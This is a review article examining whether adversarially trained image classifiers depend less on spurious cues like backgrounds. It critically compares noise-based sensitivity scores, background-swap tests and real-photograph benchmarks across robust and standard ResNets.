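# Whether adversarially robust image models rely less on spurious correlations

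## What adversarial training changes, and why it was expected to weaken spurious cues

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. During training, an algorithm alters each image slightly, in whatever way most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the altered image. Researchers call the resulting model robust. Another well-known weakness of image classifiers is that they learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany the right answer in the training photographs without determining it, such as the scenery in which an animal usually appears.

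Many researchers expected adversarial training to also reduce reliance on spurious cues. Whether it does depends on the cue and on the type and size of the perturbations that the training guards against. For backgrounds, most of the evidence contradicts the expectation. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty robust models on several benchmarks and found that most of them relied on the background more than ordinary models did. However, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, derived conditions under which one type of perturbation weakens reliance on a spurious feature, though they checked these conditions only on synthetic data.

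### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 99.2% on ordinary test images and 6.4% after a simple one-step attack.

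Standard training does nothing to prevent this. It adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to minimise the average of a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's output for image x moves away from the correct label y. (The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.) No attacker appears anywhere in that objective. Mądry and colleagues put one in:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

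Here δ is a perturbation added to the image, S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and E is the average over labelled images. The inner maximum finds the perturbation in S that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum then adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the loss stays low for an image, no perturbation in S can make the model misclassify it, because every other perturbation in S gives a loss no higher. This guarantee does not extend to perturbations outside S.

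Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the image. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It moves every pixel a small amount in that direction and, if the result lies outside the allowed set, projects it back to the nearest allowed point. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and took seven steps of size 2. Seven such steps could move a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to enforce the limit of 8. The perturbed image then serves as an ordinary training example for one parameter update. Because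 the update changes the model, the next one needs new perturbations.

To test how good the approximation was, the same researchers restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Gradient-based attacks are therefore unlikely to find a much more damaging perturbation, although isolated ones could still exist. Their robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images with standard training. Robust models typically lose some clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed test images from the training distribution, which complicates almost every comparison between them and standard models.

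### Attack norms and budgets

The set S needs a definition of how large a perturbation is. Researchers mostly use one of three measures, called norms, together with a budget ε that caps the size. Take an image of only four pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and a budget of 0.2:

| Norm | Size of a perturbation | Largest change to one pixel alone | Largest equal change to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
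| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.2 | 0.05 each |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.2 | 0.1 each |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.2 | 0.2 each |

The choice of norm matters a great deal for spurious cues. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, all pixels share one perturbation budget, so changing the background more leaves less for the object. Under ℓ∞, each pixel has its own limit, so an attacker can perturb both fully.

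The same numerical budget allows very different attacks under different norms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, has 150,528 values. An ℓ2 budget of 3, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.008, or roughly 2/255. The same budget could instead switch nine values from fully dark to fully bright, leaving the rest unchanged.

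Moayeri and colleagues used models trained at five budgets under each of two norms. For the ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, clean ImageNet accuracy falls from 75.8% with standard training as follows:

| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1/255 | 72.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 2/255 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 4/255 | 63.9% |
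| 5 | 56.1% | 8/255 | 54.5% |

The two models in each row have lost about the same amount of clean accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues offer this as a basis for comparing across norms, but acknowledge that it is rough because the two kinds of training defend against different kinds of perturbation.

### Core features, spurious features and worst-group accuracy

A core feature is a property of the image that belongs to the labelled object, such as the shape of a bird's bill. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset for training models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Most waterbirds appear against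 water and most landbirds against land, so the background usually predicts the label, but it is misleading for a waterbird standing in a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

A model could get all 56 images wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average training accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Their standard ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had fitted the training images perfectly in every group, including the rare ones, so the failure showed only on new images. Kumar (2026) still uses this measure in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, and raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% by rebalancing the training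 data.

A spurious cue, in the sense used here, can still be informative. Using the background makes a model more accurate as long as new images come from the same source as the training images, but less accurate when the correlation between background and label no longer holds.

### Robust and non-robust features

The expectation that adversarial training would help draws much of its force from an account of why adversarial examples exist at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they come from patterns that really do predict the label. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, they define:

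- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives attack: the average of y · f(x + δ) stays above zero even when δ is the worst allowed perturbation for each image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails that test, so that allowed perturbations can destroy or reverse its link to the label.

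*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy model to show how adversarial training can make a classifier discard fragile evidence. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. Another 10,000 features are almost pure noise, each with variance 1 and a mean shifted by 0.04 towards the label. Each is nearly useless alone, but averaging them cancels the noise and gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, so standard training relies on them. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.08 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.04 to −0.04, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same attack only reduces the strong feature's correlation with the label from 0.90 to 0.82. Adversarial training in this setting therefore produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and is right 95% of the time, attacked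 or not, which is slightly less accurate than standard training when there is no attack.

Ilyas and colleagues claim that ordinary image datasets contain many fragile but predictive patterns that people cannot see, and support this with experiments on specially constructed training sets. They add that these patterns need not be the only source of adversarial examples. When an imperceptible pattern predicts as well as an ear or a tail, standard training does not favor either. Adversarial training favors the ear or tail because an attacker can alter the imperceptible pattern to mislead the model.

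### From fragile features to human ones

Tsipras and colleagues reason that training against a set of perturbations makes a model insensitive to them. People are already insensitive to tiny pixel changes, so a robust model should be closer to human vision. Their visualisations seemed to support this. Plots of the pixels that most affect the loss showed edges and other recognisable structure for robust models, but something close to random noise for standard ones. Large perturbations computed on robust models made an image look like another class. A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), describes robust training as imposing a "human prior" on what a model can learn. One survey, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), cautions that claims of human alignment rest mostly on such visualisations. A visualisation that highlights a dog's face does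 not establish how much the lawn behind the dog affected the model's prediction.

Other researchers explicitly linked adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) divide the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not. Both shape the image, so style and label become statistically linked among images that look alike. A network can fit that link without learning the content, and an attacker then exploits it. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability comes from the model's focus on spurious correlations, and cite Ilyas and colleagues in support. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) identify the same cause in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) postulates that background and colour features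 may be responsible. If this explanation were complete, a model that was no longer vulnerable would also no longer rely on spurious correlations.

It is a mistake to treat "fragile" and "spurious" as the same property. A non-robust feature is defined by a correlation and a set of perturbations, not by whether it belongs to the object, so all four combinations are possible. A duck's outline is core and probably robust. The fine detail of its feathers is also core, but a change of a few brightness levels may erase it. A faint regularity left by one photographer's camera would be spurious and fragile. The lake behind the duck is spurious but hard to perturb, since turning it into forest means changing thousands of pixels by far more than 8 levels out of 255.

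Adversarial training should discourage use of the feathers and the camera trace, and leave the outline and the lake. Whether the model then relies more or less on spurious features depends on whether it lost more genuine or more spurious evidence. The lake still predicts the label during training, because a perturbed duck still has its lake behind it. Zhang and colleagues note that imperceptible perturbations hardly ever change an image's style drastically. The lake may also become more useful to the model because, as Moayeri and colleagues point out, using both bird and background forces the attacker to spread a single perturbation budget over both.

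None of this shows what real networks do. A model might detect the lake's water from a faint ripple texture. That evidence would be fragile too, and adversarial training might well remove it. But we need separate evidence to conclude that a robust model is human-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), a later paper on comparing models with brains, cites findings that robust networks may not use human-like features unless explicitly trained to.

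### Four measurements that can disagree

Discussions of the subject often confuse four quantities. Sensitivity to a region is how much a model's accuracy falls when an experimenter adds noise to the object or to its surroundings. The accuracy lost when a correlation breaks is the difference between a model's accuracy on objects with their usual backgrounds and its accuracy on objects with the wrong ones. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst, rather than a difference between two accuracies. Resistance to attack is accuracy on adversarially perturbed images.

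A model can have a smaller accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds and still be less accurate on the unusual ones. Suppose a standard model classifies 95% of birds correctly on their usual backgrounds and 75% on unusual ones, while a robust model manages 80% and 65%. The robust model has the smaller gap, 15 points against 20, but is less accurate on the hard cases. Neither number alone makes clear which model relies more on backgrounds, particularly since the robust model has less accuracy to lose. Resistance to attack is an even less direct measure of reliance on spurious cues, because tests of it normally leave the spurious correlation in place. A model can owe part of its accuracy under attack to a spurious cue, as long as the cue still predicts the label in the test images.

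## Noise tests of which image regions robust models use

Noise tests gave the first sign that adversarial training might increase reliance on backgrounds. In a noise test, an experimenter adds random noise to the object in each photograph and records the model's accuracy, then repeats the test with noise on everything except the object. If noise on the object lowers accuracy far more than noise on the surroundings does, the model presumably relies mostly on the object. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, justify the test by arguing that noise in a region a model does not use should have no effect, so the model must use any region where noise lowers its accuracy.

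The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value in the chosen region changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) preferred noise to painting the region black because noise leaves the content of the image visible, which helps when the outline of the region is inaccurate. Faults in sensors and circuits cause similar noise in real photographs.

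### From two accuracies to one score

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, combined the two accuracies into a score called relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is the average of the two. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more and negative when noise on the background does.

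The gap between the two accuracies would be misleading by itself, because some models tolerate noise much better than others. Noise can leave a model's accuracy close to 100% in both tests or reduce it to nearly zero in both, and in either case the gap is small whichever region the model relies on. RFS therefore divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.80 with noise on the background and 0.60 with noise on the object. The two accuracies add up to 1.40, and neither can exceed 1, so the most unequal pair with that total is 1.00 and 0.40. The gap of 0.20 is a third of the largest possible gap of 0.60, which gives an RFS of 0.33. If another model's accuracies are 0.60 and 0.40, the most unequal pair with the same total is 1.00 and 0.00. The largest possible gap is then 1.00, so the same gap of 0.20 gives an RFS of 0.20.

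Clean accuracy does not appear in the formula, which turns out to matter for comparisons between robust and standard models.

### RIVAL10

Adding noise to the object alone requires knowing where the object is, so for the RIVAL10 dataset, Moayeri and colleagues paid workers to outline the object in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs. The photographs come from 20 classes, merged in pairs into ten broader ones such as ship, bird, truck and deer (gazelles and impalas). The outlines do not depend on what any model responds to, because people drew them.

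The researchers adapted every model to the same ten-way task by freezing its weights and training only a linear head, a new final layer that combines the network's existing features into ten class scores. Every model then classified more than 90% of the unmodified test images correctly. The standard ResNet-50 reached 99.1%, and the robust one, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, reached 93.8%. Two such models differ by about 13 points on the full ImageNet task, so the easier task removes much of the difference in clean accuracy.

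The researchers tested each model at seven noise levels, with σ from 30 to 210 on a scale of 0 to 255, and drew the noise randomly ten times for each image and level. They also tested vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and networks trained without class labels. Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than standard ResNets. SimCLR, a ResNet trained by matching altered views of the same photograph, had the next lowest. The researchers found the result for robust models somewhat surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater adversarial vulnerability.

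A possible flaw in this test is that noise with the same σ adds up to more over a large background than over a small object. Repeating the test with noise of a fixed ℓ2 norm gave nearly identical trends.

The researchers also replaced backgrounds with uniform grey. Robust ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. The researchers then trained new linear heads on the greyed images to test whether the features still held enough information about the object for a head to use. Only heads trained on the transformers' features reached high accuracy, so the features themselves were at least part of the problem for both standard and robust ResNets.

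The researchers also measured how well saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, matched the hand-drawn outlines. The average match was similar across models despite the large differences in RFS, and on some measures robust ResNets matched the outlines particularly well. The maps alone gave no reason to suspect that robust models rely more on backgrounds. The researchers concluded that saliency maps may not fully show what a model is sensitive to. That seems reasonable, but the disagreement could also count against the noise test, since nobody knows independently which regions the models use.

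Foreground sensitivity also varied widely with the kind of object. Models of roughly equal size tended to have low foreground sensitivity for ships and birds, and often lost more accuracy from noise on the background than from noise on the object. The saliency maps that matched the object outlines worst suggested that this was because the models were responding to water and coastlines for ships, and to twigs and branches for birds. A single RFS value averages over these differences.

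### Salient ImageNet-1M

Ten broad classes are a small part of what an ImageNet model can recognise. Singla and colleagues extended the noise test to nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which meant marking the relevant regions in hundreds of thousands of images. Outlining them by hand would have been very expensive, so they used a neural network to find the regions and people to label them, a method from *Salient ImageNet*:

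1. For each class, they took a robust ResNet-50 and picked the five neurons in its last hidden layer that contributed most to predicting that class.
2. They showed workers the images that activated each neuron most strongly, with the responsible region highlighted. Five workers voted on whether the neuron responded to the object itself or to something else. The votes made 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron core, and 630 spurious.
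3. For each test image, they merged the highlighted regions of the core neurons into one mask and enlarged it, because the original regions often missed parts of the object. Everything outside the mask counted as non-core.

The masks are soft, with values between 0 and 1 that control how much noise each pixel receives. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) uses the same formula as RFS, with the masked core region in place of the hand-drawn object.

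Singla and colleagues tested 42 models on the set's 226,946 images, with noise at σ = 0.25 on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. Nearly all the models kept their original final layer and chose among all 1,000 classes. The researchers consider this an advantage over RIVAL10, because training a new head for ten broad classes could discard some core features or introduce biases.

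Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. By comparison, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, so the choice of architecture made a larger difference than adversarial training did. The figure of 0.38 is an average over four robust models, and the individual results are less uniform:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost to noise outside the core region | Points lost to noise on the core region | RCS |
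|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 85.4% | 6.7 | 37.2 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 budget 1 | 86.4% | 11.1 | 47.4 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 budget 3 | 80.8% | 8.0 | 32.8 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 1 | 91.7% | 7.1 | 35.5 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 3 | 82.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 |

The whole decline comes from the models trained with a budget of 3. At a budget of 1, both robust networks scored slightly higher than their standard counterparts. Standard networks also differ a good deal from one another, which is a reason for caution. A standard ResNet-34, which the average of 0.44 leaves out, scored 0.57, and the gap between it and the standard ResNet-18 is about as large as the effect of the larger budget.

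### The grid of twenty robust ResNets

The RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M comparisons each included only four robust networks, all trained against ℓ2 attacks. Later in 2022, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty for *Explicit Tradeoffs*, covering every combination of two backbones (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two attack norms (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five budgets for each norm. All twenty came from one public collection and shared a training schedule of 90 passes through ImageNet, with three attack steps per image, which makes it easier to attribute differences between them to the norm and the budget.

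| Score | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| RFS, on RIVAL10 | Falls as the budget grows | Falls |
| RCS, on Salient ImageNet-1M | Falls as the budget grows | Does not fall |

The finding that the ℓ2 budget matters for RFS conflicts with the original RIVAL10 study, which found that it made little difference. The grid is better evidence because it includes more budgets, from 0.25 to 5. The original study compared only 1 and 3, so a trend would have been harder to see. The two experiments also trained their linear heads for different lengths of time. On Salient ImageNet-1M, the budget clearly mattered even between 1 and 3, as the table of individual models shows.

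The split between RFS and RCS under ℓ∞ training is harder to explain. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that an attacker can alter a background cue more easily when there are 1,000 classes than when there are ten with very different surroundings. It takes a smaller change to make one kind of woodland look like another than to make sky look like sea. An ℓ∞ attack might then disrupt the background cues in the 1,000-class dataset but not in the ten-class one. This is how the researchers connect the result to their theory of feature scale, but they did not test the conjecture directly. RFS also depends on the new head, which learns a task in which backgrounds are unusually informative, so a low RFS may partly reflect that task.

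The researchers then repeated the tests on other architectures. For a wider version of ResNet-50, with the same norms and budgets, both scores fell again, and fell more under ℓ2 training, though RCS fell less consistently than RFS. They also compared standard and robust versions of five other convolutional networks, including VGG and DenseNet, at an ℓ2 budget of 3, and report that the results support the main findings. The ℓ2 result therefore holds for more than one network design. Tests without noise, on ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and ObjectNet, were mostly consistent with it.

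### Whether lost accuracy means reliance

The noise test rests on the assumption that if noise in a region lowers a model's accuracy, the model uses that region. But a ResNet averages its features over all positions before the final layer, so noise in the background can change that average even if the background gave the model no evidence about the class. When discussing the greyed backgrounds, Moayeri and colleagues raise the related possibility that changing one part of an image may affect how a model processes the rest. A low RFS could therefore mean that a model uses the background, or that noise there easily disrupts its predictions.

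Robust models may also respond to noise differently from standard models. Adversarial training covers only perturbations far smaller than the test noise. With σ at 0.25, noise over half of a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 69 before clipping, compared with a training budget of 3. Random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size, but adversarial training does not determine how a model should behave under perturbations this large. Heavy noise also hides fine detail more thoroughly than large shapes. If robust and standard models depend on these to different degrees, the same noise removes different amounts of useful evidence from each. The denominator in RFS and RCS adjusts for how well a model tolerates noise on average, but cannot correct for these differences.

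Clean accuracy also complicates the comparison. In the Salient ImageNet-1M results, noise outside the core region lowered accuracy by 7.8 points for the standard ResNet-50 and 5.1 points for the robust one with a budget of 3. Noise on the core region lowered it by 34.6 and 25.7 points, or about 4.5 and 5 times as much. If anything, these losses suggest that the robust model relied slightly less on the surroundings, yet its RCS was 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the standard model.

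This happens because the formula compares the gap with one that would require the model to score 100% with noisy surroundings, and the robust model scores just 82% without noise. For ResNet-18, the losses do support the published conclusion, since the same ratio fell from 5.5 to 4.1 at a budget of 3. So part of the decline in RCS reflects lower clean accuracy, and how much seems to depend on the network. This problem affects RIVAL10 less because its linear heads brought the accuracy of standard and robust models to within about five points of each other.

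Singla and colleagues made their dataset's masks using the neurons of a robust ResNet-50, which may have affected the comparison too. If a standard model recognises an animal partly by a fine texture that the robust network ignores, that texture may lie outside the mask, and the test will count it as part of the surroundings. This would make standard models look more dependent on the surroundings than they are, so it probably works against the finding. Enlarging the masks should also reduce the problem.

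For the test set, the researchers chose the images that most strongly activated these same neurons. That choice appears to favor robust models. On ordinary ImageNet images, the robust ResNet-18 with a budget of 1 is about seven points less accurate than the standard one, but on these images it is one point more accurate. Most of the networks had also been trained on these images, because the dataset is drawn from ImageNet's training set. RIVAL10 has some of the same overlap, as its creators acknowledge. It is unclear whether this overlap favors the robust or the standard models.

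RCS also depends on ordinary details of training. Singla and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50s on the part of the dataset not set aside for testing. Their standard baseline, trained without random cropping or similar alterations of the images, scored 0.62, while the pretrained standard ResNet-50 in the table scored 0.46. That difference is as large as the one between the pretrained model and its robust counterpart with a budget of 3, even though neither standard model had adversarial training. However, the baseline was also tested on images it had not seen before. In the 42-model comparison, the standard and robust ResNets came from different collections, so ordinary training details could also explain some of the difference between them.

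In the same experiments, the researchers raised RCS to 0.76 by adding noise to non-core regions during training and penalising the model's sensitivity to those regions. The model may have learned to rely on the object, or it may have learned to tolerate the same noise that the test applies, and RCS alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Singla and colleagues also ran one analysis without noise. They compared neuron activations in the robust ResNet-50 for images it correctly assigned to a class and images it wrongly assigned to the same class. For 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious neurons more strongly, and the core neurons less strongly, than the correctly assigned ones. In one case, the model mistook a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. For 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and spurious features helped to correct mistakes.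 This is good evidence that a robust model uses spurious cues and that they often mislead it. The researchers did not run the same analysis on a standard model, so the analysis cannot show that adversarial training made the problem worse.

### Independent evidence

All three noise studies come from the same group at the University of Maryland, and Moayeri and Feizi co-wrote each one. Their agreement adds some support to the findings, because RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M use different masks and classification tasks. But the three studies share a method and a formula, and most of the weaknesses above apply to more than one of them. No independent group seems to have replicated the noise tests on robust and standard models. Wang and colleagues did not repeat them in their 2026 follow-up to the twenty-model study.

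Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) make the most direct criticism in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They object that adding noise to "core" and "spurious" regions found through a network's neurons had produced no significant difference in performance. This is hard to reconcile with the ResNet results on Salient ImageNet-1M, where noise on the core region lowered accuracy by at least four times as many points as noise elsewhere. Their other objection is more persuasive. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger a class when the object itself is absent, and a noise test cannot show whether a feature does this. For example, a model might, like a person, be more confident that it is looking at a hummingbird when it sees a bird feeder, without mistaking an empty feeder for a hummingbird.

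Neuhaus and colleagues therefore searched for real photographs that show only the spurious feature, and found that models label pictures of feeders without birds as hummingbirds. They had identified the feeder and 321 other spurious features by inspecting a robust ResNet-50, and most of these features also misled a wide range of other classifiers. Robust and standard models thus seem to pick up many of the same cues, but how strongly each kind relies on them remains an open question.

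A much larger comparison also gives the noise results little support. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including object focus, which they measured by how much accuracy a model lost when backgrounds were replaced with those of other classes. They summarise the effects of adversarial training as better resistance to attack, better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images and more use of shape, but lower accuracy and less even performance across classes. They don't list object focus as either improved or worsened. However, replacing a background tests something different from adding noise to it, because a new background can supply evidence for the wrong class.

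## Background swaps and photographs taken in unfamiliar settings

Researchers have also tested robust models on images without added noise, either by pasting objects into other photographs or by using photographs of objects in unusual settings. Robust models usually lost more accuracy than standard models. However, they started with lower clean accuracy, and it is hard to tell how much of the extra loss comes from that.

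### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images in each. An algorithm cuts out the object in each photograph, and the researchers paste it onto a new background. Two of the resulting sets matter most here:

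- In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another image of the same class, so a dog appears where some other dog was photographed.
- In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class, so it no longer says anything about the label.

The background gap is a model's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets are made by cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background that can lower accuracy by themselves. The subtraction largely cancels out their effect, whereas comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would exaggerate the effect of the background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) applies the same idea more strictly, matching images one by one and keeping a pair only if the same object appears in the same place in both.

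A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points. When Xiao and colleagues trained the same architecture only on images from the nine classes, the gap was 14.3 points. They could not fully explain why it was larger. Using more training images hardly changed the gap, and dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced it by only 2.3 points. The gap therefore depends on training details unrelated to adversarial attacks.

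Xiao and colleagues trained models on images from this dataset with the object removed. These models still classified 40 to 50% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing, so the backgrounds alone reveal a lot about the class. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers also found a background that made a standard model predict the background's class instead of the object's.

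Xiao and colleagues had already tested robust models in the original paper, two years before the twenty-model study. In an appendix, they compared several ways of reducing the gap and reported that adversarial training "does not help". Three of the four authors had also co-written the 2019 paper on robust and non-robust features, so they had some reason to expect it to help. In the appendix, Xiao and colleagues describe the training only as robust to ℓp perturbations, without discussing norms or budgets, and they do not claim that it makes the gap worse.

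Training on Mixed-Rand images worked much better. The resulting model scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, but its accuracy on unmodified images was 73.2%, against 86.0% for a model trained on ordinary photographs. Random backgrounds remove the correlation between background and object from the training data, while adversarial perturbations mostly leave it in place.

### Background gaps of the twenty robust models

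Moayeri and colleagues measured the background gap for all twenty of their robust ResNets. Each of ImageNet's relevant classes belongs to one of the nine broad classes, so they translated each prediction into its broad class instead of training a new final layer, as they had for RIVAL10.

Nine of the ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks had larger gaps than the standard models, but only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks did. The count alone is therefore no evidence that ℓ∞ training usually increases the gap. Under both norms, however, the gaps tended to grow with the attack budget.

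The researchers also calculated the relative gap, which is the background gap as a percentage of accuracy on Mixed-Same. It was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. Breaking the correlation with the background therefore reduced the robust model's accuracy by about twice as large a proportion.

The results for Wide ResNet-50, a version of the network that is twice as wide, were less consistent. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, the robust model's gap was 50% larger than the standard model's. But some robust Wide ResNets had smaller gaps than the standard one, and ℓ∞ training in particular sometimes seemed to reduce reliance on the background. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that lower clean accuracy may partly explain the smaller gaps, because a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose. They add that their theory can explain why ℓ∞ training might make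 a model ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would make a model rely on one less than standard training does.

Results from the five other architectures tested at an ℓ2 budget of 3 supported the main finding. The ImageNet-9 evidence is therefore fairly consistent for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training.

### How lower clean accuracy affects the gap

At the largest budgets, the robust ResNet-50s are about 20 points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard one. Even without any change in how they use backgrounds, models this different could have different gaps. Dividing by accuracy is one way to adjust for this, but it is not the only one, and the choice can change the conclusion. Take two invented models:

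| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Mixed-Same | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy on Mixed-Rand | 80% | 60% |
| Absolute gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Relative gap | 11% | 14% |
| Increase in errors | From 10% to 20% | From 30% to 40% |

The absolute gaps are equal. The relative gap makes Model B look more reliant on backgrounds, but Model A's error rate doubles while Model B's rises by a third. None of these measures is obviously the right one.

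A better approach is to look at how the gap varies among standard models. Xiao and colleagues found that it tends to shrink as accuracy rises, which means that less accurate models usually have larger gaps. Three of the standard ImageNet models they tested illustrate this (the relative gaps follow from their figures):

| Standard model | ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Relative gap |
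|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points | 19.5% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 7.3% |

MobileNet-v3, a small network designed for phones, had no adversarial training, yet its relative gap is slightly larger than the robust ResNet-50's 18.9%, so a gap of that size is not specific to robust models. Accuracy does not fully explain the gap either, since EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet and one has twice the gap of the other.

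Comparing models with similar clean accuracy would be more informative. For example, the robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 1 scores 70.4% on ImageNet and the standard ResNet-18 scores 69.8%, although these models also differ in size. Moayeri and colleagues instead base their conclusions on comparisons with more accurate standard models.

Lower accuracy cannot easily explain one comparison in their results. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ models come in pairs with roughly equal clean accuracy, but the ℓ2 models have larger gaps than the standard models more often than the ℓ∞ models do. The attack norm must therefore matter in some way other than through accuracy. It is unclear which norm has the unusual effect. ℓ2 training may increase reliance on backgrounds, or ℓ∞ training may reduce it while ℓ2 training leaves models about as reliant as others of the same accuracy.

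### ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

Pasted images look artificial, so Moayeri and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs. Its creators had workers photograph household objects in their own homes, against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. The dataset shares 113 classes with ImageNet. For comparison, Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. These corruptions degrade both the object and the background but leave the object in its original setting, so a corrupted photograph of a boat still has water in it.

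For each model, the researchers divided accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. This ratio was roughly the same for robust and standard models on ImageNet-C, but it was lower for robust models on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes models worse at handling new kinds of images only when the change breaks a spurious correlation. They found the same pattern for Wide ResNets and the five other architectures.

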